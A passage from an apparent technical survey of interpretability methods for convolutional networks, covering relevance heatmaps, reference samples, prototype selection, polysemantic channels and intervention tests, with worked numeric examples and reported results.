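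Rules that favour positive contributions also make heatmaps more stable when the input changes slightly. Montavon and colleagues moved a handwritten 2 gradually across the input of a digit classifier and added up the relevance in each quarter of the image. The classifier's output changed relatively little and the LRP scores changed fairly smoothly, but the scores of gradient-based methods varied sharply from one position to the next.

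### Averaging over shifted inputs

Montavon and colleagues recommend another remedy for noise from large strides or poorly trained filters in the first layer. One shifts the picture by a few pixels, computes a heatmap, shifts the heatmap back, and repeats this for several shifts. The final heatmap is the average:

R*(x) = (1/|T|) Σ τ⁻¹(R(τ(x))), over all shifts τ in the set T

Each input meets a different weight of the kernel after each shift, so the regular grid from the stride averages out.

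The method has two limits. An input of zero stays zero after every shift, so under LRP-0 the gaps at zero crossings remain. Shifting the input may also change the activation that the heatmap is meant to explain. If the series (1, 2, 0, 1) moves one step to the right and its last value wraps around to the front, it becomes (1, 1, 2, 0). Neither window now contains a rise, and channel B's activation falls from 2 to 0. The average of the two maps is (-0.5, 1, 0, 0.5), which adds up to 1, matches neither activation, and so explains neither input. A network whose response hardly changes under small shifts avoids this problem, but a channel in an early layer with a large stride may be very sensitive to them.

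### Smoother replacements for strided layers

Herdt and colleagues leave the input alone and change the strided layers inside the network. They compare three ways of doing so:

- **Backward averaging** shifts the gradient below each strided layer by zero or one pixel in each direction and averages the four results. The forward pass stays the same.
- **Forward averaging** runs each strided layer on four shifted copies of its input and averages the outputs, so that the gradient is smooth without further changes.
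- **A surrogate** replaces each strided layer with an ordinary convolution, a step that shrinks the grid by interpolation, and another ordinary convolution. Training adjusts the new layers until they reproduce the outputs of the old one.

In the example with the kernel rows (1, 1) and (1, -1), averaging turns the grid of 1 and -1 into a uniform 0.5. But averaging erases the map for channel B, because the alternating signs are the pattern for this channel. Its gradient of (-1, 1, -1, 1) becomes (1, -1, 1, -1) after a shift by one step, so the average is zero everywhere.

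The surrogates are almost as accurate as the original networks. On ImageNet, ResNet-34 classified 73.3 percent of pictures correctly and its surrogate 73.1 percent. Forward averaging lowered accuracy to 53.3 percent, so its heatmaps explain a considerably worse network. The drop was smaller for ResNet-50, where the original reached 76.2 percent, the surrogate 76.1 percent and the version with forward averaging 73.0 percent.

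Herdt and colleagues also tested whether the smoother maps pick out the right pixels. The insertion score rises if adding the highest-rated pixels to a blurred picture quickly restores the prediction. The deletion score should be low, meaning that greying those pixels out quickly destroys it. These are the average changes for maps computed in hidden layers of the ImageNet networks, with the attribution method DeepLIFT:

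| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 2.1% higher | 11.8% higher |
| Backward averaging | 0.8% higher | 16.2% higher |
| Forward averaging | 7.0% lower | 44.2% higher |

The deletion scores got worse under all three methods. Herdt and colleagues suggest that strides make some pixels count more than others, so the original network may rely on fewer pixels, while the surrogate relies on pixels more evenly. If so, part of the checkerboard accurately described the original network. This is the best evidence here for the objection that a smooth explanation can mislead, although it comes from image classifiers and from DeepLIFT rather than LRP.

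### Summing over regions, segments and sensors

Because relevance is additive, one can also reduce scatter by adding up the scores of neighbouring points. Montavon and colleagues call this pooling. The usual image heatmap already does it, since each pixel's score is the sum of its red, green and blue scores.

Moreno, Alghowinem and colleagues (2026), in *Expresso-AI*, pool the scores much further. Their network estimates the severity of depression from video of a face. A short clip of 16 frames has about 600,000 input values, each with its own score from DeepLIFT. Adding the scores over colours gives a heatmap for each frame. Adding all the scores within each frame gives 16 numbers, which show when the relevant moments occurred. They also sum the scores within the mouth, the nose, the jaw and each eye and eyebrow. The sums over colours and within frames preserve the total because every score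 goes into exactly one group, but the sums over facial regions don't, because they leave out everything outside those regions.

In a time series with several sensors, one can add the relevance scores across sensors to get a score for each moment, or across time to get a score for each sensor. Either way, positive and negative scores may cancel.

The boundaries between groups also matter. Adding channel B's scores (-1, 2, 0, 1) in pairs gives two sums of 1, which are the activations of the two nodes. Grouping the middle two inputs instead gives sums of -1, 2 and 1, which makes the middle group look the most important even though the series falls there.

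But choosing boundaries carefully may not be worth the effort. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, 2025) compared eight ways of cutting a series into segments, using five datasets and four classifiers. They estimated a Shapley value for each segment by replacing the whole segment with zeros or average values. The number of segments affected the quality of the explanations more than the cutting method did, and segments of equal length usually worked as well as any other kind.

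Papadeas and colleagues also divide each segment's score by the segment's length before assigning it to the points. Many researchers make the mistake of giving each point the full score, so a segment of ten points with a score of 5 contributes 50 to the total. With the division, each point gets 0.5 and the segment contributes 5. This correction improved the results in the vast majority of cases. It can also change the ranking of points, because long segments no longer have an advantage.

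Methods for time series increasingly start from segments. *CoLaX* (2026) learns short characteristic shapes, called shapelets, from the data. It scores the segments that match them and gives each time step the score of its segment. The scores show how strong an effect is, but not whether it counts for or against the prediction. *EXCODER* (2026) turns a series into a sequence of discrete symbols and then explains predictions with runs of up to three symbols. In its example plots, these runs mark the relevant parts more precisely than single points do. *EXCODER* also reports how often the same run occurred with the same label in the training data.

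These methods and the one from Papadeas and colleagues explain a classifier's output. To apply them to a channel, we would score each segment by its effect on the channel's activation, which would require many forward passes instead of LRP's single backward pass.

### Relevance of frequencies

If a channel responds to a vibration or a musical pitch, no single moment is more important than another. Suppose a node multiplies the input by a sine wave and sums the products. When the input is the same wave, the relevance of each moment is the square of the sine, which falls to zero twice per cycle. The heatmap is therefore a row of separate bumps, and cutting the series into segments wouldn't help much.

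Vielhaben and colleagues therefore convert the relevance of moments into the relevance of frequencies. Any series is a sum of waves with different frequencies, and the Fourier transform finds them. Let x_(n,k) be the value at moment n of the wave with frequency k. These values add up to x_n, so one can treat the sum as one more layer below the input and apply LRP-0 to it:

R_k = Σ_n (x_(n,k) / x_n) R_n

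The total relevance stays the same. The calculation needs only the series and its heatmap, so it works as easily with Channel-LRP or a conditional map as with ordinary LRP.

The series (1, 2, 0, 1) is the sum of three waves: a constant of 1, a slow wave (0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5) and a fast wave (-0.5, 0.5, -0.5, 0.5). Channel B's two nodes respond only to the fast wave, so it should get all the relevance. At the third input, however, the formula divides zero by zero. Vielhaben and colleagues set such terms to zero, which gives the three waves relevances of 1, -0.5 and 1.5. Using the slope c_n instead of R_n / x_n would give the correct values, 0, 0 and 2. The difference should be small in recordings with few exact zeros.

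The method was tested on artificial series of 2,560 points, in which a network had to detect which of four frequencies were present. In the ordinary heatmap, relevance was spread almost evenly over the series. After the relevance was converted to frequencies, 94 percent of the positive relevance fell on the correct ones, or 80 percent when the series contained more noise.

Relevance assigned to frequencies, however, does not show when in the series they mattered. A short-time Fourier transform recovers some of the timing by analysing one window of the series after another, but shorter windows separate frequencies less well. In the task with little noise, the share of relevance on the correct frequencies was 80 percent with windows half as long as the series, 67 percent with a quarter and 36 percent with a tenth. Smooth, overlapping windows reduce false frequencies at the window edges, but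 then the relevance within each stretch of time no longer adds up to the original amount.

An ordinary heatmap can hide what a network relies on. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network to recognise spoken digits after adding noise to every recording of a zero. The network learned to use the noise and classified 98 percent of noisy recordings as zeros, whatever digit was spoken. In the ordinary heatmap, the only visible sign of this was some relevance in the silence before and after the word. In the frequency map, relevance was concentrated below 50 hertz, where the noise was.

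The other network classified heartbeats. For one normal beat, the ordinary heatmap was easy to read but misleading. It highlighted the main spike, as a cardiologist might expect, while the frequency map assigned much of the relevance to frequency zero, the average level of the signal. Frequency zero had the highest relevance in 44 percent of the test recordings.

Frequency maps are not always the better choice. Describing a channel that responds to one sharp drop takes many frequencies, so a plot of the drop itself would be much simpler. The method also treats each sensor separately, so it cannot show that a channel compares two of them.

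### Plotting relevance against value

In their 2021 follow-up, Cho and colleagues kept the individual scores but plotted them differently. They first collect segments that activate a channel and group those that resemble the same example. A Value-LRP plot shows every point of every segment in a group, with its value on one axis and its relevance on the other. The segment the user wants to understand appears in colour, and the rest of the group appears in grey.

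The grey points show which scores are normal for a given value in this group. A single high score in a heatmap could be an accident of one recording. If the same values have high scores throughout the group, the score more likely reflects how the channel works.

One group for channel 4 of the gesture network contains segments with an uneven start, a stepped middle and a small bump at the end. Segment 6685 fits this well, and its plot curves upwards, so values far from the mean have the highest relevance. Segment 4740 is in the same group, but its middle is shorter and taller, and it has a steep drop where the relevance declines slightly instead of rising.

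Exceptions like this drop are probably more informative than the general curve, which LRP-0 tends to produce anyway. For a channel in the first layer, the relevance of a point at a single node is its value times a fixed weight. The points therefore lie on straight lines through the origin, one for each weight in the kernel. Channel B would give two lines, one rising and one falling. The plot can show something that the weights do not only in higher layers, where the factor multiplying the value depends on the rest of the segment.

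The plot also discards the order of the points, which defines a shape, so Cho and colleagues show an ordinary plot of the segment and its scores next to it. The method makes relevance scores easier to compare but does not turn them into a continuous pattern.

### Highly activated periods

Cho and colleagues' main remedy in 2020 was to stop scoring points altogether. They start from the same nodes as Channel-LRP, those above the channel's 5 percent threshold. Instead of running a backward pass, they take everything those nodes can see:

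highly activated period = the union of the receptive fields of the highly activated nodes

Suppose channel A in the small network has a threshold of 2. Only A1, with an activation of 3, exceeds it, so the highly activated period consists of the first two inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, both nodes would exceed it and the period would cover the whole series. Cho and colleagues then cluster the periods from many series to find typical shapes.

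The result has none of the gaps described above, but this continuity follows from the definition. A receptive field in these networks is an unbroken stretch of input, so every period consists of unbroken stretches. A channel with random weights would produce them too. The node with the kernel (-1, 0, 0, 0, 1) would also produce them, and its period would include three points that have no effect on it. The continuity of the segments is therefore not evidence that the channel responds to a continuous shape.

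The method is closely related to the flat rule. If one starts at the highly activated nodes and uses the flat rule in every layer, the inputs that receive relevance are those in the highly activated period. The period weights these inputs equally, but influence within a receptive field is usually concentrated near its centre. The period therefore overstates how much of the series matters, especially in high layers, where the fields are long.

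The architecture also determines how long the segments are. In one nine-layer network, the receptive fields grow from 15 time steps in the first layer to 91 in the last. Cho and colleagues found that longer filters produced fields of up to 97 steps, and shorter ones fields of only up to 40. The recordings of human activity in this experiment are 128 steps long, so a segment from the top layer covers 76 percent of the recording with the longer filters and 31 percent with the shorter ones. They report that low layers respond to sharp local changes and high layers to slow trends. That may well be true, but a segment that covers most of a recording will show any slow trend in it, whatever the channel has learned.

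Neighbouring nodes have overlapping receptive fields and often exceed the threshold together, so the same stretch of the series appears several times. Cho and colleagues remove some of these duplicates from their plots. In the 2021 version, they keep the segments most similar to the typical example of their group. This makes the plots clearer but also makes the channel look more consistent than it is.

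The project page, *Clustered Pattern of Highly Activated Nodes*, uses a recording of the word "happy" to argue that continuity in time is essential for understanding a time series. It provides the recording together with the parts that each method selects. The highly activated period sounds like "ae", the vowel of the first syllable. The selection based on LRP contains muted stretches, which may make it sound unnatural.

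The example is a good argument for using the continuous version to learn roughly what a channel responds to, because people recognise a vowel from an unbroken stretch of sound. It is weaker evidence about which parts of the sound the channel uses. If the input is a sound wave, it crosses zero hundreds of times a second, and LRP-0 assigns little relevance near each crossing. Muting the points with low relevance would therefore chop up the vowel even if the channel responded to all of it. The continuous version would sound like "ae" even if the channel used only one of the vowel's frequencies.

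The two methods can also be combined, since they start from the same nodes. One can use the highly activated period to choose which stretch of the series to display, then colour the curve within it by relevance. For channel B, the user would see both rises in full, and the colours would show that the first depends on a high end point as well as a low start. Cho and colleagues compared the methods rather than combining them. They altered the rest of the series and measured which selection kept the channel's activation steadier. The segments did slightly better in most conditions.

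## What pattern a channel detects

A heatmap shows where in an input a channel matters, but not which pattern the channel detects there. If a channel's relevance falls on the red stripe on a woodpecker's head, the channel might respond to red, to stripes, to the edge between dark and light feathers, or to heads in general. To narrow this down, researchers collect other inputs, called reference samples, in which the same channel is strongly active or highly relevant, and look for what the samples have in common.

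One can also generate an image by adjusting its pixels to maximize the channel's activation. Achtibat and colleagues prefer real images because generated ones can activate a channel strongly without resembling anything in the data, and people in user studies had more trouble interpreting them.

### Reference samples by activation and by relevance

To find reference samples, one scores every input x in a dataset, sorts the dataset by score and keeps the first few, often eight. The traditional method, activation maximisation, uses the channel's activations a_p. Achtibat and colleagues introduced relevance maximisation (RelMax), which uses the relevances R_p instead. Either method can take the sum or the maximum over the positions p:

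| Score of input x | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Σ_p a_p(x) | max_p a_p(x) |
| Relevance | Σ_p R_p(x, θ) | max_p R_p(x, θ) |

The condition set θ specifies the output where the backward pass starts. This output can be each picture's true class, its predicted class, or one class for the whole dataset.

The two methods can disagree even in the small network from the first section. The series (4, 0, 0, 0) gives channel A activations of 4 and 0, and the series (0, 0, 0, 3) gives it 0 and 3. The first series ranks higher by summed activation, 4 to 3. But the output layer doubles the second node's activation, so the second series ranks higher by relevance, 6 to 4.

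The difference is larger when a node above the channel doesn't activate at all. If this node computes max(0, x1 - x2) from two channels, an input with activations of 5 and 6 leaves it at zero, so no relevance reaches either channel through it. An input with activations of 3 and 1 gives it a value of 2, which propagates back as 3 to the first channel and -1 to the second. Activation maximisation picks the first input as an example for both channels, although this node passes nothing on. In an intermediate layer of a ResNet, Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between the average activation and the average relevance of the nodes in one channel. For a single strongly active node, the correlation across pictures was 0.55.

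RelMax also depends on the class. Channel B of the small network lowers the output, so its relevance for that output is never positive. The series with the highest relevance are therefore ones where channel B is inactive, which don't show what it detects. To get series with steep rises, one has to sort by lowest relevance first or start the propagation from another output that channel B raises.

This dependence can help show what a channel detects. Channel 457 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 contributes most, on average, to the classes "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". Its reference samples for these classes show berries, stripes and the red skin on a hen's head, so the obvious common element is red. Channel 209 contributes most to "thimble", "limpkin" (a speckled bird) and "chain mail", which share a texture of regular dots. The method doesn't need labelled pictures for this,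 because the backward pass can start at any class.

### How different the samples are

Achtibat and colleagues compared the two methods on several channels:

| Channel | Samples with high activation | Samples with high relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 350, upper layer of VGG-16 | brightly coloured cars, bananas, artichokes | alligators, crocodiles, limousines |
| 323, last convolutional layer of VGG-16 | by maximum: dog legs with long fur; by sum: maritime scenes | maritime scenes |
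| 126, upper layer of VGG-16 | by sum: round shapes and orange objects; by maximum: bow ties and neckties | bow ties and neckties |
| 55, first layer of a bird classifier | green areas | yellow areas |

Channel 350 responds to cars and to coarse patterns. Bananas and artichokes activate it strongly, but the network mostly uses the coarse pattern to recognise reptile scales. In the alligator picture that ranks first by relevance, the channel is the second most relevant in its layer, with 5.1 percent of the total absolute relevance. In the ambulance picture that ranks first by activation, it ranks 27th, with 0.8 percent.

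Choosing images by a channel's maximum or summed response can give poor examples when the score doesn't suit the size of the pattern. Channel 323 seems to detect the texture of water, which usually covers a large area, so the maximum selects odd images with one strong response. Channel 126 seems to detect bow ties, which are small, so the sum selects poor examples. RelMax gave similar samples with either score.

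Achtibat and colleagues picked these channels as illustrations, and their standard of comparison favours RelMax. They decided that channel 323 is about the sea by looking at the classes for which it has the highest average relevance. Samples chosen by relevance are bound to fit those classes better than samples chosen by activation.

The bird classifier provides a more independent check, because a first-layer channel's kernel directly shows which colours the channel prefers. Channels 55 and 38 both have large positive weights for green. Channel 38 also has negative weights for red, so adding red to a green area lowers its activation. Channel 55 has negative weights for blue instead, and its activation barely falls when added red turns the green into yellow. So channel 55 responds to green, as its most activating pictures suggest, but it also responds to yellow, and the classifier uses it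 to detect yellow. Neither set of samples is wrong, and Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both.

They also measured how much the sets of pictures overlap in every convolutional layer of VGG-16. The sets chosen by summed relevance and by maximum relevance shared more pictures than the sets chosen by summed activation and by maximum activation. RelMax is therefore less sensitive to the arbitrary choice between sum and maximum, though both scores could still be misleading. Sets chosen by relevance and by activation shared less than 30 percent of their pictures, even when both used the sum. The overlap is hard to interpret in low layers. Almost every photograph contains some red stripes, so two sets for a red-stripe channel can have no pictures in common and still show the same pattern.

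### Cropping and masking the samples

A whole picture usually contains much more than the channel's pattern, so Achtibat and colleagues crop each reference sample to the receptive field of the channel's most active or most relevant node. They find this field by running the flat rule from that node. Nodes near the edge of a channel have smaller fields, because part of their window extends beyond the picture.

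In high layers, the receptive field may cover most of the picture, so cropping removes little. The second step is to compute a heatmap for the channel within the cropped area. The propagation can start at the channel's activations, to show what activates the channel, or at a class output, to show what the network uses. Achtibat and colleagues smooth this heatmap and black out the parts of the picture where it is below 40 percent of its highest value.

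In one set of samples, the most striking features were a red spot on a bird's head and a blue spark from a drill. Masking left only the stripes on the bird's breast and the hair-like sparks to the right of the drill. The researchers admit that the striking features had distracted them too. In another set, a picture of a field of flowers was included because of some orange pots in a corner.

Masking makes a set of samples look more uniform because it removes most of what differs between them. This helps if the heatmap is right. But if the propagation rule leaves out part of the pattern, as z-plus does with the low value at the start of a rise, the mask hides that part in every sample, and a viewer can't tell that it is missing.

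### Typical segments of a time series

The same procedure works for time series if people can read a plot of the data. Achtibat and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts heartbeats into five categories. For each channel, they cropped the most relevant beats to the channel's receptive field, which gave a handful of short curves.

Cho and colleagues wanted to summarise all the segments that activate a channel, rather than only the top few. They collect the receptive fields of the highly activated nodes and cluster these segments with a self-organising map. The map is an 8 by 8 grid whose cells each hold a curve as long as the segments, with random values at first. For each segment in turn, training finds the cell with the closest curve and moves this curve and those of neighbouring cells towards the segment, so neighbouring cells end up with similar curves. Each segment then belongs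 to the cell with the closest curve, which makes 64 groups.

For a group of n segments s_1 to s_n, the typical pattern is the mean at each time step t, and the variance shows how much the segments differ there:

mean_t = (1/n) Σ_i s_(i,t)

variance_t = (1/n) Σ_i (s_(i,t) - mean_t)²

The plot shows the mean as a line and the variance as a shaded band around it. When Cho and colleagues matched new recordings to these groups, the poorly matched segments differed from the mean mostly where the band was wide.

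They also tried k-means, Gaussian mixtures and k-shape, a clustering method for time series. They preferred the self-organising map because its means seemed to represent the segments well and nearby groups look alike. In the network for hand gestures, for example, one channel in the second layer responds to eight groups that lie close together on the map. They compared the methods using plots and gave no score for each method.

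The groups are less specific to a channel than they appear in the plots. The clustering pools segments from all the channels of a layer, so each channel gets a selection of the layer's 64 patterns rather than patterns of its own. The variance also describes every segment in the group, including those that activated other channels. A wide band might mean that many shapes activate the channel, or that the group combines segments from several channels that each respond to a narrower range of shapes.

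Cho and colleagues link channels to classes in a similar way. They count how often each pattern activates a channel, multiply this by how often the pattern occurs in a class, and add up the products over all patterns. By this measure, a channel that responds to a W shape is linked to class 6. But the measure doesn't capture whether the channel raises the score for class 6, as channel relevance would.

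### Prototypes that tolerate shifts in time

Clustering segments by the distance between their curves works poorly when the same pattern appears at different positions. For example, the segments (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have the same peak, one step apart. The squared distance between them is 2, while the squared distance from either to a flat line of zeros is 1. A clustering method may therefore put the two peaks in separate groups. If it puts them together, their mean is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), a lower, wider bump that appears in neither segment.

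Shifted copies are common in this kind of data, because the receptive fields of neighbouring nodes overlap.

The 2021 follow-up by Cho and colleagues addresses both problems. It represents each group by a prototype, which is a real segment rather than a blurred average. It also compares segments by the network's features instead of the segments' raw values.

The prototypes should represent the whole collection of segments. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far they fall short of this. It requires a kernel k(x, y), a function that says how similar two segments are. (This kernel has nothing to do with the weights of a convolution.) In the form given by *CPDA* (2026), a paper on transferring time-series models to new data, the squared discrepancy is

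MMD² = E[k(x, x')] - 2 E[k(x, p)] + E[k(p, p')]

where x and x' are segments from the data, p and p' are prototypes, and E is the average over all pairs. The choice of prototypes doesn't affect the first term. To make the discrepancy small, the prototypes must resemble the data (second term) and differ from one another (third term).

*Streaming Methods for Restricted Strongly Convex Functions with Applications to Prototype Selection* (2018) turns this into a quantity to maximise:

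l(w) = wᵀμ - ½ wᵀKw

Here w holds a weight for each candidate prototype, K holds the similarities between all pairs of segments, and μ holds each segment's average similarity to the whole collection. Trying every combination of prototypes would take too long, so the usual algorithm greedily adds one prototype at a time.

The standard kernel for raw values is a radial basis function such as exp(-d²), where d is the distance between two segments. It gives the two peaks a similarity of 0.14 to each other and 0.37 to the flat line, so it has the same trouble with shifts as clustering does. Cho and colleagues replace it with

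k(x, y) = φ(x) · φ(y)

where φ(x) is a list of feature values that the network computes from segment x. As a simple case, let the only feature be the highest value anywhere in the segment, which is what a max-pooling layer would compute. Both peaks have a feature of 1 and the flat line has 0. The similarity is now 1 between the peaks and 0 between a peak and the flat line.

Real features behave like this to some extent. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so shifting the input mostly shifts the activations, and pooling then hides small shifts. In the gesture data, the prototypes selected for groups 2 and 7 using the kernel on raw values were shifted versions of the same pattern. The researchers thought the prototypes selected using network features reflected the shapes better.

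This tolerance to shifts is limited because pooling hides shifts only within each group of pooled nodes, and the output of a layer with a large stride can change a lot when the input shifts by a single step, as happens in channel B. Network features also group segments that the network represents similarly. This is appropriate for explaining the network, but some segments in a group may look unrelated to a person.

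### Channels with several patterns

Some channels are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns rather than the single pattern assumed so far. Channel 350 of VGG-16, for example, responds to cars and reptile scales. A channel that responds to varied forms of the same thing, such as red, green and sliced apples, is not polysemantic, although the boundary is a matter of judgement.

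A network can benefit from sharing a channel in this way if it needs to detect more patterns than it has channels. This sharing, known as superposition, does little harm if the patterns rarely occur together. Achtibat and colleagues cite earlier work that found polysemantic channels to be rare in networks trained on ImageNet, while *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes them as frequent. How common they are depends on how different two patterns must be to count as unrelated.

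Hesse and colleagues propose a measurable criterion for polysemantic channels. They first look for channels that matter to at least two classes, meaning that the channel's share of the relevance exceeds a threshold in a large enough fraction of each class's training pictures. Such a channel isn't necessarily polysemantic, since two breeds of dog may share a channel for floppy ears. But if it detects the same pattern in each class, it should receive its activation from the same channels in the layer below.

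So they compute how much each channel in the layer below contributes to the channel in question. They use activation times gradient, which is equivalent to LRP-0 in ReLU networks, and start from the channel's summed activation. Averaging over a class's pictures gives a list of contributions v for that class. The channel is polysemantic for classes 1 and 2 if the cosine similarity of the two lists is below a threshold γ:

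(v_1 · v_2) / (|v_1| |v_2|) < γ

In the experiments, γ is 0.5. Suppose three channels in the layer below contribute (4, 0, 1) to the channel for pictures of clocks and (0, 3, 1) for pictures of cauliflower. The cosine similarity between these vectors is 0.08, so the two classes activate the channel through almost entirely different inputs.

### Splitting a polysemantic channel

The same lists show how to split the channel. Hesse and colleagues assign a lower channel to one class if its contribution there is sufficiently larger than for the other class. In the example, the first lower channel belongs to clocks, the second to cauliflower, and the third to both. Three new channels replace the original, with copies of its weights:

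- The clock channel keeps the connections to the first and third lower channels.
- The cauliflower channel keeps those to the second and third.
- A residual channel keeps only the connection to the third.

The next layer adds the first two new channels and subtracts the residual, because otherwise the shared input would count twice. For a clock picture with contributions of (4, 0, 1), the new channels have values of 5, 1 and 1, which give the original value of 5 + 1 - 1 = 5. The network's output therefore stays the same.

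Hesse and colleagues tested this on the penultimate layer of ResNet-50. They split every channel that met their criterion and used new pictures from the two classes concerned. The table gives the average activation of each new channel as a percentage of the original channel's activation:

| Pictures from | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | -9% | 0% |
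| Second class | -21% | 125% | 0% |

The main example is channel 1660, which responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower. After the split, one new channel behaves like the original for clocks and hardly responds to cauliflower, and the other does the reverse. An image generated to activate the first new channel still shows some faint cauliflower texture, perhaps because of the shared connections.

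The numbers are good evidence that the split carries over to pictures the researchers didn't use to make it. They are weaker evidence that the original channels detected two unrelated patterns. The procedure removes the connections that matter most for one class, so the response to that class should weaken somewhat anyway. A channel that detects red might receive its activation through different lower channels for strawberries and ambulances. It would then meet the criterion even though "red" describes it well. Channel 1660 only just qualifies, with a similarity of 0.47.

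The criterion compares classes rather than patterns, so it also misses polysemantic channels that detect unrelated patterns within the same class. Hesse and colleagues expect the method to work better in late layers, where patterns correspond more closely to classes.

A related method, PURE (2024), clusters the ways in which the layers below activate a channel but leaves the network unchanged. It can identify which of a channel's patterns is present in a picture, but because it doesn't create separate channels, one can't easily generate an image for each pattern. Choosing RelMax samples by class is a simpler partial remedy that would separate clocks from cauliflower but wouldn't identify the connections responsible.

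### Several channels with one pattern

The opposite problem is that several channels may respond to the same pattern, so a user has to look at the same thing many times. Achtibat and colleagues measure the similarity of two channels, q and p, by comparing their grids of activations, z_q and z_p, on the same pictures. For each of channel q's reference samples they compute

cos(z_q, z_p) = (z_q · z_p) / (|z_q| |z_p|)

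and take the average. They repeat this with channel p's reference samples and average the two results. After a ReLU, no activation is negative, so the similarity lies between 0 (never active in the same place) and 1 (always active in the same proportions).

A plot that places similar channels close together often has recognisable neighbourhoods. In one layer of VGG-16, the patterns detected along a chain of six channels go from waves through turquoise water and corals to sand and grass. Another chain starts with cat faces, continues with other flat-faced animals with dark eyes, and ends with plain round shapes.

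High similarity means only that two channels are active in the same places. In the small network, channel A has activations of 3 and 1, and channel B has 1 and 1. Their similarity for this series is 0.89, even though the channels affect the output in opposite directions. The filters for buttons and keyboards are a real example. Before merging channels, one should therefore also check that they have similar relevance for the same classes.

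### From hundreds of maps to ten

Even without duplicates, there may be too many channels to inspect. ResNet-34 has about 8,000, and Concept Relevance Propagation can produce a conditional map for each. *Less Is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of maps to inspect by combining maps rather than channels.

They rank the maps for a picture by their total relevance and put the highest-ranked ones into a matrix M, with one row per map and one column per pixel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates M as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

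M ≈ W · H

Each of the ten rows of H is a new map, and W contains the amount of each new map that goes into each original one. For example, the three maps (4, 2, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3) can be built from only two rows, (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3), because the first map is twice the second.

Each new map belongs to one picture, and birds in different pictures face different ways. To match the new maps across pictures, Kondapaneni and colleagues compare each one with the original maps of the same picture. This gives a list of similarities, one for each channel, which doesn't depend on where the bird is. Maps with similar lists form a cluster, such as "white wing patch". Each class of birds had at most seven clusters.

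This method combines channels whose relevance falls on the same pixels, so it loses some of the separation between channels that conditional maps were meant to provide. For example, a channel for the colour of an eye and one for its shape are likely to end up in the same map. The factorisation also can't represent negative values, so evidence against a class has to be handled separately.

### Directions and subspaces instead of channels

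If a channel can detect several patterns, and a pattern can involve more than one channel, channels may be the wrong unit to study. An alternative is to look for directions, which are weighted combinations of the channels in a layer.

The simplest way to find a direction that corresponds to a pattern requires labelled pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations for pictures with the pattern, such as stripes, from those for pictures without it. The direction that separates them is a concept activation vector. Sparse autoencoders, which don't need labels, translate a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Hesse and colleagues point out that this translation only approximates the original network.

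Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, choose directions by their relevance. Let a be the list of activations at one position, and write the relevance of channel i as a_i c_i, where the factor c_i comes from the backward pass. The relevance of a direction u of length 1 is then

R_u = (u · a)(u · c)

If the directions are at right angles to each other and there are as many of them as channels, their relevances add up to the same total as the channels' relevances, so conservation still holds.

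Suppose two channels have activations of 3 and 1 and the output is their difference, 2. The channels' relevances are then 3 and -1. The direction (1, -1)/√2, which measures the difference between the channels, has a relevance of 2, and the direction (1, 1)/√2, which measures their sum, has a relevance of 0. The first direction accounts for the whole output, whereas the channels divide it into two parts that partly cancel.

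The first method finds the directions with the highest average relevance over many inputs. These are the leading eigenvectors of the average of a cᵀ + c aᵀ, so the solution has a closed form. Each direction may mix several patterns, so the second method searches for several subspaces at once, each made up of a few directions. It favours solutions in which different subspaces are highly relevant for different inputs. Each subspace then gets its own heatmap, much as a channel does in Concept Relevance Propagation.

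Subspaces avoid the assumption that patterns match individual channels, but they depend on more choices: the class, the inputs, the propagation rule and the number of subspaces. They are also unlabeled, so a user still needs reference samples to find out what each one represents.

### What a name can get wrong

Names such as "fur" or "red spot" make channels easy to discuss, but they are guesses based on a few examples, and some channels are hard to name at all. When Achtibat and colleagues explained a picture of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels in one layer had heatmaps on the animal's face, but the reference samples for those channels did not make clear what they detect there.

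The dataset can also make a channel's name too broad or too narrow. In a dataset of only birds, the reference samples for a channel often show the same species, so they share many features. Adding ImageNet pictures made it much easier to see that one channel in the bird classifier responds to small dots and another to red spots.

Even careful researchers can name channels inconsistently. Achtibat and colleagues describe channel 41 of the heartbeat network as detecting a high value followed by a valley in one place, and a "low, rising signal" in another. They also identified four channels for dogs' legs, two for long hair and two for short. Yet for a brown, long-haired dog, they report high relevance for channels 282 and 359, the two they assigned to short hair. Unless one of the channel numbers is a misprint, the names don't predict what the network uses the channels for.

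One proposed remedy is to name the patterns with MILAN, a model trained to describe sets of reference samples in words. This removes the differences between individual viewers, but MILAN is given the same samples, so it can't correct for an unrepresentative set.

A small set can easily miss a second pattern. If a fifth of the pictures that strongly activate a channel show a second pattern, there is a 17 percent chance that eight of them picked at random will all show the first. But the top eight are chosen by activation strength, so if the first pattern activates the channel more strongly, it may fill all eight places no matter how common the second is. The algorithm described in deel-ai's *MMDCritic*, part of the documentation of a software library, can partly guard against this because it selects both prototypes and "criticisms", the samples that the prototypes represent worst. A name that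 fits the prototypes but not the criticisms is probably incomplete.

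## Testing channel explanations by intervention

Reference samples and heatmaps only describe the network as it normally runs. For example, they may suggest that a channel detects keyboards and that its evidence lies on the keys. An intervention tests such an explanation by changing something and measuring the effect. Changing the input and measuring the channel's activation tests an explanation of what activates the channel, while changing the channel and measuring the output tests an explanation of what the channel contributes. A good result on one test is little evidence for the other, because a channel can respond reliably to a pattern that has no effect on the output.

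### Changing the input and watching the channel

Researchers first used such tests on heatmaps for a network's output. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) altered the regions that a heatmap ranks highest and measured how the classification score changed. On three image datasets, LRP outperformed both gradients and Zeiler and Fergus's method.

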